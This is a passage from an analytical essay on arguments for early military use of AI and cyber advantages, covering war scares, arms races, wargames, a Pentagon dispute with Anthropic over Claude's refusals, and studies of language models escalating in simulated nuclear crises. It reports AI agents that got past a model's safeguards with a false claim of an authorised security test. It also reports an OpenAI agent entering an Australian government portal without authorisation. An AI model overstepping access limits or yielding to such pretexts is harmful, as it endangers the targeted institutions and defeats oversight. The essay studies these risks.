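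In the example above, a low score would raise q, because it suggested that an American attack was becoming more tempting. The calculation was less objective than it looked, because people had chosen the weights, and nobody could test a prediction about a surprise attack that had never happened. The reports from abroad were not an independent check either. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that because Moscow had asked for alarming signs, his colleagues sent in ones they did not believe.

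Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues that they did not expect an attack during the NATO exercise of November 1983, which other historians treat as the most dangerous moment. In any case, the Soviet Union didn't strike, so RYAN is better evidence of how a government can persuade itself that it is falling behind than of what it will do next.

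Germany's mistake about nerve agents had the opposite effect. German chemists looking for insecticides discovered tabun in 1936 and sarin in 1938. Both stop the nerves from controlling the muscles and were far deadlier than the gases of the First World War. Germany produced about 12,000 tonnes of tabun. The Allies had nothing comparable and did not know that Germany did.

Germany had a secret, working weapon, the nerve agent tabun, but its leaders did not believe that the Allies lacked it. In May 1943 Hitler asked about the Allies' chemical weapons, and Otto Ambros, a chemist and manager at IG Farben, told him that they probably knew about tabun too. Much of the chemistry had been published in journals, and Ambros expected the Allies to be able to produce more than Germany could. German specialists had also noticed that American journals no longer mentioned related compounds, and they suspected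 secret weapons research. The Americans were in fact protecting work on insecticides.

The belief made German leaders expect to gain less from striking first, since they thought the Allies would reply in kind. They also had other reasons for restraint. Allied bombers could have dropped older gases such as mustard on German cities, and the German army depended on horses, which are hard to protect from gas. So nobody knows whether Germany would have used tabun if Ambros had answered differently.

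German leaders overestimated their enemy, as the Allies did when they feared a German atomic bomb and as Americans later did over the missile gap. Leaders who overestimate a rival have reason to hold back if they think it would only retaliate, but reason to strike first if they think it is about to attack. Premise 4 therefore requires a government to judge a rival's intentions as well as its machines.

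### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 American officials argued in public about whether their own machines were held back. The dispute began the previous autumn, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to let the armed forces use Claude, its main model, for "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic dropped most of its conditions but kept two, which barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said the model was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the mass surveillance AI would make possible.

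On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, then declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that usually goes to firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

Neither of the two conditions concerned code-breaking or sabotage. By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for Pentagon users already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The company also had no technical way to enforce its conditions, because it could not see what military users asked the model, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. The government's ban applied to every use, including the hacking that Anthropic permitted.

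The Pentagon's best argument is that an officer who relies on a model during an operation has to know that it will follow orders. The government argued that a refusal could lead to deaths, and it had evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one that the concern about refusals was reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that the majority thought the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company did nothing further to the model.

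Contracts can cause delay too. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, declared in the California case that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two conditions. That would be hard in the middle of a battle. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement for the America First Policy Institute, argues that a company can't reasonably keep control over lawful military uses of a tool that a mission depends on.

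Anthropic can answer that the refusals came from its commercial model at a public health agency, not from the version it makes for national security users, and that it worked promptly to fix them. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before approving it. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. Switching suppliers would therefore not remove a risk that comes from unpredictability.

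Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in the California case on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. She pointed out that days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply its models under the Defense Production Act, a law for goods essential to national security. Her ruling does not directly contradict the D.C. Circuit's, because they concern separate designations under separate laws. The law in the California case requires a hostile motive, but the D.C. Circuit held that the law in its case does not.

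An officer using a model sees its refusals as a fault, while the company that trained it sees them as a restriction. The public record contains one clear set of refusals, which occurred at a civilian agency using the wrong version of the model. They justify careful testing, but they are weak evidence that Anthropic was holding back American military AI.

The dispute was still open in late November. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the court's record suggests it will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

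Michael told the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's products were "definitely" still a risk, and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two in the California record.

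A foreign observer could not have told from the official position what the military was using. CNBC reported that American forces had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. In mid-July several large contractors received orders to remove the company's products from Air Force weapons and control systems by 1 September, and about a month later they learned they did not have to do so immediately.

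### The charge of unilateral disarmament

The NSA, part of the Pentagon, kept testing Mythos despite the ban. According to Hindustan Times, a senior official who had recently left the government told the New York Times that ending all use of Mythos would be like "unilateral disarmament".

The best argument for this view is about defence. NSA officials said that without Mythos it would be much harder to find and fix flaws in American military systems. According to Help Net Security, organisations with early access to Mythos models reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July. These are Anthropic's figures, and many of the flaws may be minor, but Anthropic and its partners have found more than 33,000 that they rated critical or high in severity. A country that gave up such a tool would leave more flaws unfixed while attackers' own tools kept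 improving.

But the official was describing a complete ban, and the NSA never faced one. The agency could also turn to other suppliers. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did as well as the first version of Mythos Preview, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon just after the break with Anthropic. Losing one of several similar models would slow the NSA down while its staff adapted their methods, but it would be much less serious than disarmament.

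Washington also held its own agency back by accident. In June, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the NSA's temporary loss of access to Mythos 5, which came after the administration had ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models. Such a case calls for an administrative correction, and the belief that "ours do not work" would be a poor reason for sabotage or war.

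### How far behind China is

Several estimates put the best Chinese models months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. AISI compared open and closed models on cyber tasks and found a gap of four to seven months. American experts consulted by the New York Times thought the Chinese models could be six months behind or less.

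AISI earlier estimated that the length of cyber task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months. On that trend, a model six months behind the leader would handle tasks about 40 per cent as long (1/2^(6/4.7) = 0.41). That is a substantial lead, but it does not fit the belief that "theirs do not work yet". The Chinese model Kimi K3 has already completed AISI's simulated attack, though less often than the best American models.

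These estimates compare only models that outsiders can test, but companies on both sides have unreleased models, and either government may have a secret one. The estimates also measure how long China takes to reach a level the United States has already reached. If that lag stays at seven months, China keeps matching older American models but never takes the lead, so the American advantage does not have to expire.

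#### The case that China is held back

Chips are the best reason to think that the tests understate the American lead. A model needs chips to run as well as to be trained. AISI runs one attack at a time, but a wartime campaign might need thousands of agents working at once. A country with too few chips could not run them all, so its campaign could be much smaller even if its model were only slightly worse.

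However, this belief gives the United States little reason to attack early, because it can try to preserve the shortage through export controls. That approach depends on consistent policy, and Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, called U.S. policy on chip exports "incoherent".

Chinese leaders may see the shortage differently. Their situation fits the second belief, because their rival has better models and more chips. They can respond by bargaining for chips, building their own or trying to damage the American projects. If they also think Washington wants to exploit the shortage while it lasts, Schelling's problem applies to them.

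#### The case that China is not held back

A weaker model that follows every instruction can be more useful to a hacker than a stronger one that refuses. In *Dark models*, Lee (2026) reports that TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, found that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state more than doubled their attacks after delegating reconnaissance and malware development to DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and other open models. TeamT5's chief analyst said DeepSeek was fairly powerful and had "very low cyber guardrails".

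In July a system of up to eight AI agents spent four days attacking the Taiwanese government. It mapped 21 systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security company Dream analysed the attack but could not determine which model the agents used, so it may have been an American one. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by claiming to be carrying out an authorised security test, and safeguards that can be bypassed with a false claim do little to hold anyone back.

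Having fewer safeguards helps hackers who use public models but matters less in a contest between intelligence agencies. The version of Claude for American national security users has no safeguard that can block a request, although its training may still lead it to refuse some. American companies also complain that the government's voluntary safety reviews exempt open models, which many Chinese developers make. Reviews could delay an American release by weeks, but the government can give its own agencies access in the meantime.

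#### China's claim to have an equal model

In June 2026 the Croatian news site tportal reported that China claimed to have an AI "cyber nuclear weapon" to rival the most advanced American models. James Griffiths, a former GCHQ employee, said nobody could yet confirm the claim. He thought it might be a show of strength, meant to warn that China would respond in kind if such tools were used against it.

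The claim is useful to China whether or not it is true. In the game between Veska and Tarn, it lowers what the other side expects to gain from a first strike, much as Ambros's answer did for Hitler. It may also backfire, because an American official who believes it could conclude that time to act is running out and that his country should drop its restrictions.

American companies make large claims about their models too, but AISI has tested several of those models itself. China could make its claim more credible by letting outsiders run a similar test. It could also publish a few serious flaws that its model had found in widely used software and keep the rest secret. Green and Long's argument suggests that a state with plenty of substitutes might do this. Until then, the public evidence supports a lag of several months for China's released models but does not show how its secret ones compare.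 That evidence could not give an American planner the 71 per cent confidence that Veska needed before Tarn's apparent breakdown became a reason to attack.

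## How early use can escalate a conflict

A government that is sure its rival's machines are down still has to consider whether an attack would start a larger war. Veska's expected payoff of 3.8 from striking a crippled Tarn depends on the assumption that it would not start one. Premise 5 of the act-now argument is that the harms of early use, especially escalation, are bearable.

A small risk of escalation can reverse Veska's decision. Suppose Tarn cannot strike until it has made repairs, and Veska thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that it will strike then. Waiting is worth 3 and attacking 3.8. If an attack by either side has a probability e of growing into a war that would leave Veska with −20, attacking is worth 3.8(1 − e) − 20e and waiting is worth 3 − 5e. Waiting is then better once e exceeds 0.8/18.8, or about 4 per cent. To rely on premise 5, Veska would need an estimate good enough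 to tell a 2 per cent risk from a 6 per cent one.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Veska's exploit against the pumps at Tarn's naval fuel depots could lead to any of the three kinds of escalation. The escalation would be deliberate if Tarn traced the sabotage to Veska and bombed a Veskan port in return, knowing that this would widen the conflict.

Escalation would be inadvertent if Veska stopped the pumps at Tarn's fuel depots to slow down a fleet, but the depots also fuelled the escort ships that Tarn's missile submarines need to leave harbour. Tarn's leaders might see this as an attempt to trap their nuclear weapons in port. Escalation would be accidental if a programming error stopped the pumps a week early, while the two governments were still negotiating.

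The threat of retaliation can discourage deliberate escalation, but it doesn't prevent programming errors. To avoid escalating inadvertently, Veska would need to know what else depends on the pumps, which it may not be able to learn from outside.

### How a limited operation turns into something larger

Ben Buchanan described one mechanism in his 2016 book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. A state that fears a rival's hackers breaks into the rival's networks to find out what the hackers are planning. Its purpose is defensive, but the same access would allow sabotage. If the rival finds the intrusion, it can't tell that the purpose is defensive and has reason to assume that sabotage is planned. It may then break into the first state's networks to protect itself, which seems to confirm the first state's original fear.

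The AI agents that attacked the Taiwanese government in July 2026 left this kind of doubt. According to Lee, they copied personnel records and then turned to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Lee classes Chinese hacking of Taiwan as espionage, despite its industrial scale. Taiwan is used to such intrusions. Its National Security Bureau counted 2.4 million attempts a day against government networks in 2024, and people Lee met there this July mentioned the figure without much alarm.

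Defenders might be less calm in a crisis. Suppose saboteurs are ten times as likely as spies to break into an energy company. If a defender believes that 1 per cent of a rival's intruders are preparing sabotage, it should put the chance that an intruder found in such a company is a saboteur at about 9 per cent. If a crisis leads the defender to raise its estimate from 1 per cent to 25 per cent, that chance rises to about 77 per cent, although the intruder has done nothing new.

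Early use can also escalate a conflict because nuclear and conventional forces share networks. A satellite that carries orders to an army may also carry warnings of a missile attack, so hackers who disable it to help their tanks would cut off those warnings too. Schneider (2026) argues that this entanglement, together with the complexity of the networks, makes inadvertent or accidental nuclear use more likely. Highly centralised command systems are efficient, but they can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, presumably because one successful attack on the centre could disable much of the force.

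Secrecy adds to the risk of escalation. Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* points out that attacks on nuclear command give states a reason to misrepresent the balance of power in a crisis. A state that can disable its enemy's missiles has to keep that ability secret, so the enemy still trusts its missiles and may stand firm when it would otherwise have backed down.

In 2026, General Caine claimed that the United States had disrupted Iran's communications and sensors. Iran had no nuclear weapons. If the United States did the same to a country that had them, officers in that country's command posts could easily take the disruption for the first stage of an attack on their missiles.

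Software can also draw in countries outside the conflict, as NotPetya did. Stuxnet did less damage when it escaped from Natanz because it checked for one kind of machinery, but such a check limits damage more than it limits suspicion. A government that finds foreign sabotage software in its power stations may doubt that someone else was the target.

Finally, machines may leave leaders less time to decide. Leaders are pressed to act quickly when an attack targets something they need in order to respond, such as the system that sends launch orders. An agent that breaks into a tax office in minutes does not force anyone to respond in minutes. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that new technologies can upset the expectations and routines that officials rely on in a crisis, and that AI advisers may invent facts. It also says that some new technologies could make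 crises more stable.

A government can relieve time pressure by letting junior officers or machines respond without approval, but it then has less chance to stop a mistaken response. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* recommends that governments pay for more wargames with human players, so they can observe such choices before a real crisis.

### A wargame about nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the largest test so far of how people behave with such weapons. The test was a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, held online and at military colleges, universities and a nuclear weapons laboratory. About 71 per cent of the players were American, and 16 per cent had expertise in nuclear weapons.

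Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it had invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned each team an exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither. Teams with an exploit could cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons, with a high probability of success but for an unknown length of time. Teams with a vulnerability learned that the neighbour could do the same to them.

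| Group | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | – | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | – | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 per cent did, and all of them had the exploit. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly ten teams. That is enough teams to suggest that the exploit mattered, but too few to show that an exploit alone is more dangerous than an exploit together with a vulnerability.

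Many more teams put their nuclear forces on alert, including 81 per cent in the second scenario. Real governments have used the higher levels of alert more sparingly. The United States has gone to DEFCON 2, the second-highest level, only once, during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, according to *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (2020).

In the group with only a vulnerability, 60 per cent of players in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said the vulnerability had made their team more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some explained that they doubted the weapons would work. Many theorists had instead expected the vulnerability to be the main danger, because a state that fears losing its weapons might use them first. The players' answers are some evidence against the reciprocal fear that Schelling described, at least when the fear concerns software.

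The exploit encouraged teams to plan counterforce attacks, which are attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces. In the second scenario, 43 teams described such attacks in their written plans. Twenty relied on the exploit alone, 19 combined it with other means, such as air strikes, and only four planned to attack without it.

Players also trusted the exploit more than they had reason to. The instructions described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly the same words, including the uncertainties, yet players tended to believe that their own attack would work and that they could fix their own vulnerability. In the second scenario, just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. Many players considered using an exploit less escalatory because it was covert.

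Teams with a vulnerability often tried to protect their ability to retaliate by delegating the authority to launch nuclear weapons. One planned to let lower-level commanders launch after a nuclear attack or a successful cyberattack on the command system, and to tell the neighbour about this policy. Another would have announced that every nuclear site, including submarines, had authority to retaliate if the country lost the war. Such orders might deter an attack on the command system, but under the first plan, a commander who mistook a network failure for a cyberattack could start a nuclear war.

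Schneider and colleagues made the exploit stronger than a real one would probably be, because earlier research had found that cyber operations rarely change behaviour and they wanted a case in which any effect would show. The teams faced no live opponent and made one plan per scenario, so they never had to deal with a reply. The game is therefore better evidence of what people are tempted to try than of how a war would develop. But the teams that took the greatest risks were those that believed they had a working machine, and the act-now argument is aimed at people in that position.

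A general lead in AI may be less tempting to use early than a specific exploit. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised crisis games from 2023, in which players with at least ten years of national security experience received different information about how widely a rival used AI. The difference had no observable effect on the players' strategy.

### Language models in simulated crises

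Officials may ask AI models for advice in a crisis, so researchers have put models in charge of imaginary countries. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Another 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, found models more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The wording of the scenario also strongly affected the models. Both studies used models that are long out of date.

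In Payne's own simulation, three newer models played the leaders of two nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the percentage of each model's games in which it reached each of three upper levels.

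| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats seldom worked, since opponents reduced their level of force after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions.

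In the simulation, each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally coming out one to three steps higher than the model had chosen, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began this way. In one, the model had ordered nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident turned them into a full exchange. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war.

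Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne suggests that its training made it reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance. He acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effects.

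Under the game's rules, the side that chose the more escalatory action each turn gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. A model that held back would therefore tend to lose regardless of what its opponent thought of it, so GPT-5.2's defeats in the open-ended games are weak evidence that restraint fails in real crises. Some of the models' reasoning also came from the scenarios. In every game about a rising and a declining power, Payne found models arguing that they had to act before the balance shifted, but one model was quoting a line from its instructions, "this opportunity may not come again".

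Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, object to treating games between models as wargames, because wargames are a way to study how people decide under pressure and these games produce data about models. They were not surprised that the models escalated, because published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Officials discuss their doubts in private, so those discussions never reach a model's training data.

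A large part of the gap between the 95 per cent in Payne's games and the 9 per cent of human teams that used nuclear weapons in the second scenario of the cabinet wargame could come from the length of the games. Each human team made one decision in that scenario, while Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A player with a 9 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons each turn would have a 78 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 16 turns (1 − 0.91¹⁶). This calculation assumes that each turn's decision is independent, which would not really be true of people.

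Payne's study does give officials a reason to be careful when they consult a model. The argument for acting now rests on the claim that an advantage will soon be gone, which gives the decision a deadline. An official who mentioned that deadline when asking GPT-5.2 for advice might have received a more aggressive answer than one who left it out. It is unknown whether this is true of the models that agencies are trying now, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both replaced the versions Payne tested.

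### The record of retaliation

States have rarely answered cyber operations with armed force, which supports premise 5. Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan give reasons for this in a 2019 article, *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*. A state that wants to retaliate through software may not have access to its target's systems when needed, and the effects of an operation are uncertain and usually limited. Because the damage from the first operation is also limited, leaders seldom think it worth a military response.

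Schneider and colleagues report that case studies, experiments and wargames have found little or no evidence that cyber operations increase violence within crises. Datasets of incidents between rival states, compiled by Brandon Valeriano and others, point to the same conclusion.

A recent American case fits the pattern. According to Lee, a Chinese contractor group scanned and broke into foreign networks from 2018 until June 2026, including those of Department of Energy laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. Its clients included China's security ministry and armed forces. In August the US Justice Department responded by seizing the internet domains the group's tools relied on.

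The risk of war could be higher than it appears from this record. Suppose researchers had studied 100 serious sabotage operations and none had led to war. If each operation had a 3 per cent risk of leading to war, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of that result (0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048). A 3 per cent risk is close to the 4 per cent at which Veska should wait.

The sample is also selective, because attackers who want to avoid a war choose targets unlikely to provoke one. It includes many thefts of files and some power cuts, but there is no large database of attacks on nuclear command systems. If Healey is right to suspect that states have kept the stakes low on purpose, the record shows that restrained operations bring restrained replies, but a state that followed the act-now argument might not be restrained.

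In the cabinet wargame, teams that were vulnerable themselves were more restrained in using an exploit during the milder crisis, but this restraint had nearly disappeared by the time war began. In the first scenario, 45 per cent of teams with only an exploit used it. Teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability did so about half as often, and some said that their own weakness had held them back. In the second scenario, after the invasion, 92 per cent of the teams with both used the exploit.

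Peacetime restraint also depends on people to choose the targets and, on the other side, to decide not to overreact to an intrusion. An autonomous agent can choose a target that nobody wanted it to attack.

### An AI agent in an Australian government portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal without authorisation. Australia and the United States are close allies, so an intrusion like this does not have to become a dispute between their governments. The company can explain what its agent was doing and help repair any damage.

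Suppose instead that an agent from a Veskan company enters a portal of Tarn's defence ministry. Tarn has to work out whether the Veskan government ordered the intrusion, a criminal misused the agent, or the agent went beyond its instructions. It may not even know whose agent it was, just as the security company Dream could not identify the model used against Taiwan.

Veska could deny it, but Tarn would need better evidence, such as a complete record of the agent's instructions and actions. A private company might be willing to hand that over, but an intelligence agency would find it much harder. If its agent strayed from a network it was meant to spy on into one that carried missile warnings, the agency could prove the mistake only by admitting to the spying.

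Veska must also be able to stop the agent, since Tarn will not believe an apology while the intrusion continues. Stopping it may be impossible if the agent runs on captured computers and does not need a connection to its operators.

Using many agents also raises the chance of an accidental incident, even if each agent is as careful as a human team. Suppose, with invented figures, that each mission has one chance in 10,000 of straying into a sensitive network. A human team that carries out 50 missions a year would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of causing at least one such incident, while a state that uses agents to run 10,000 missions a year would have about a 63 per cent chance.

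### The failure of the NSA's internal network

On Tuesday 17 November 2026 the NSA lost use of NSANet, the network its staff use to exchange classified information. The agency staggered arrivals at its headquarters, then told employees they could come to work as usual, and hours later restricted the site to essential staff. The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, ‘code orange’ issued* reported that the reason for the reversal was unclear. It counted seven major outages in the United States in six days, including failures of Microsoft's email service and air traffic control communications.

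The timing encouraged suspicion because President Trump was in the Philippines, about to meet the leaders of China and Russia. RedState wrote in *NSANet Down, Agency Still Running As Trump Prepares to Meet Xi* (2026) that many people would doubt the outages were a coincidence until officials explained them better. In *NSA's Top-Secret Communications Network Goes Down Amid 'Heightened' Threat Warning* (2026), RadarOnline cited one source who spoke of a "heightened security threat", but also reported that investigators had found no link between the incidents.

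Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the outage happened because some systems had not restarted as expected while the NSA was patching flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70 per cent of websites use. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reported that AI had helped to uncover the flaws, and that on 21 October the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had told organisations to patch immediately or disconnect. If these accounts are right, AI contributed to the outage without attacking anything, by speeding up the discovery of flaws that engineers then had to repair in a hurry.

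There is good reason to accept the explanation. A source inside the response confirmed Clayton's account, according to *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026). *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reported that by Friday the agency said it was operating normally. The NSA had also had such trouble before, in January 2000, when a technical failure stopped computers at its headquarters for nearly three days, according to RadarOnline.

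Even so, the early statements were not entirely consistent. The NSA spoke of "scheduled routine maintenance", while Clayton described the aftermath of an urgent repair. He dated the PHP update to about ten days earlier, but the agencies' warning was almost four weeks old. Busy officials often get such details slightly wrong, but to an analyst who already suspected an attack, the differences could look like a cover story.

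When the NSA's classified internal network went down, two officials told CBS News that there was no evidence of a cyberattack as of noon on the first day (*NSA's classified internal network goes down, sources say*, 2026). This was accurate and somewhat reassuring in peacetime, but it is weak evidence that no skilled saboteur was involved. Stuxnet ran for months while Iranian engineers saw normal readings. In a crisis between hostile states, leaders might have had to decide how to respond before the engineers finished investigating.

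An innocent rival would be in danger too. Even if China had done nothing, its leaders would have seen the Americans send most of the agency's staff home and switch to backup networks. They might have concluded that the United States was preparing for war, or that they had a brief chance to act while American intelligence was working badly.

The outage stayed harmless because the backup networks worked, intelligence sharing with allies continued, and the president could still receive urgent reports. These are also the practical defences against escalation, because leaders who can still get information and communicate have less reason to hurry. A state that had delegated its launch authority, as some of the wargame teams did, would have had less protection. If its commanders had orders to retaliate for a successful attack on their network, they would have had to judge for themselves whether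 a failed update was an attack.

Early sabotage would make later accidents of this kind more dangerous. The models of when to use an exploit include the loss of the secret and, in some versions, the retaliation that follows, but not the suspicion that remains. If an enemy had sabotaged American networks a few months earlier, officials would have found it much harder to believe that a failed PHP update caused the outage, and the United States might have retaliated against the enemy for something it did not do.

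## What military AI debates took from earlier arms races

Leaders who expect an attack may blame a rival for a failed software update. In peacetime, the same expectation can lead them to build weapons that the rival then feels it has to match. People who debate military AI often cite past arms races to support or question premise 3 of the act-now argument, that the rival will catch up or overtake.

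### What counts as an arms race

In an arms race, each side builds up its military largely because the other does. The strategist Colin Gray added in *The Arms Race Phenomenon* (1971) that the two sides see each other as adversaries and rapidly expand or improve their forces. A navy that replaces a worn-out frigate with a slightly better one is only modernising, because it would have bought the new ship whatever its rivals did.

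One way to test whether a competition is an arms race is to ask what each side would do if the other stopped. Much of American companies' AI spending is ordinary commercial competition, because they would still compete with one another for customers if every Chinese AI laboratory closed. The US Department of War's approach is closer to an arms race, since its January 2026 strategy memorandum directs officials to accept extra risk in order to win. But the same chips, and often the same models, serve both commercial and military purposes, so it is hard to say how much of the effort is military.

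Researchers disagree about whether arms races lead to war. Michael Wallace, in *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race, but only 3 of the other 71. Critics pointed out that he had counted each pair of countries in the world wars as a separate dispute. When Paul Diehl recoded the data in 1983, only about a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war. Even a strong correlation would not show that the weapons caused the wars, because states also arm when they expect to fight.

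### Fear and weakness as causes

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two accounts of how rivalries between states get worse. In the spiral account, both states mainly want to be safe, but each mistakes the other's defensive weapons for preparations to attack. In the deterrence account, one state wants to expand, and it attacks or makes demands when its opponent looks weak or hesitant.

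Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, described the spiral with equations. In a simplified version, Veska sets next year's military budget at 10 units plus k times what Tarn spends this year, and Tarn follows the same rule. If k is 0.5, both budgets settle at 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. If k is 0.9, they settle at 100, and if k is 1 or more, they keep growing.

Overestimating a rival's spending has the same effect as a higher k. Suppose k is 0.5 but each government overestimates the other's spending by half. Each then behaves as if k were 0.75, and the budgets settle at 40 instead of 20. If k is 0.7, the same error raises the effective value to 1.05, and spending that would have levelled off grows without limit.

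Richardson's equations leave out intentions, which are central to the deterrence account. Restraint calms a rival that is afraid but may encourage one that wants to expand, so a government has to judge which kind it faces. Suppose Veska loses 10 units by building more weapons. If it doesn't build them, it loses 40 if Tarn is aggressive and nothing if Tarn is only afraid. Veska should build if it thinks the chance that Tarn is aggressive is above 25 per cent. If building would also set off a spiral with a frightened Tarn, and Veska would lose another 20 as a result, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. Two officials who agree about Tarn's weapons can therefore recommend opposite policies because they disagree about its intentions.

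### Four races

#### Battleships after 1906

Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906. With ten 12-inch guns and turbine engines, the ship outclassed every other battleship afloat, including Britain's own. This reduced the value of the lead Britain had built over decades and gave Germany a chance to compete despite its smaller fleet. A version of premise 3 supported the case of Admiral Fisher, who pushed the design through, since the United States and Japan were already working on similar ships.

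The German navy minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, wanted a fleet large enough that Britain would not risk fighting it. He expected Britain to become more accommodating, but it built more ships and moved closer to France and Russia. In 1909 the Admiralty feared that Germany was secretly speeding up construction and would have at least 17 dreadnoughts by spring 1912. A public campaign demanded eight new ships, and the government ordered them. Germany had nine dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service at the end of March 1912.

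The British were right that Tirpitz was building warships against them, but wrong that he was secretly speeding up construction. He had promised some contracts early, which made the suspicion reasonable, but the yards did not finish the ships any faster. Germany then shifted money to its army, and Britain still had a clear lead when war came in 1914. The war began over the Balkans, but the naval race may have made Britain more willing to join it. Historians disagree about how much.

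#### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, grew out of fear that Germany would build one first. The fear was reasonable in 1939 because chemists in Berlin had just discovered nuclear fission and the German army had started a research project. The physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter warning President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed.

In 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and the work continued on a small scale. The Americans did not know this. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American laboratory at Los Alamos soon afterwards, because the threat of a German bomb had been his reason for working there. Nearly everyone else stayed. The United States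 was still fighting Japan, and it used the bomb there in August 1945.

The race with Germany had therefore been one-sided for more than two years. This shows that a programme can continue after the fear that prompted it has passed. It does not show that starting the project was a mistake, since nobody in 1939 could have known what the German army would decide in 1942.

#### The missile gap

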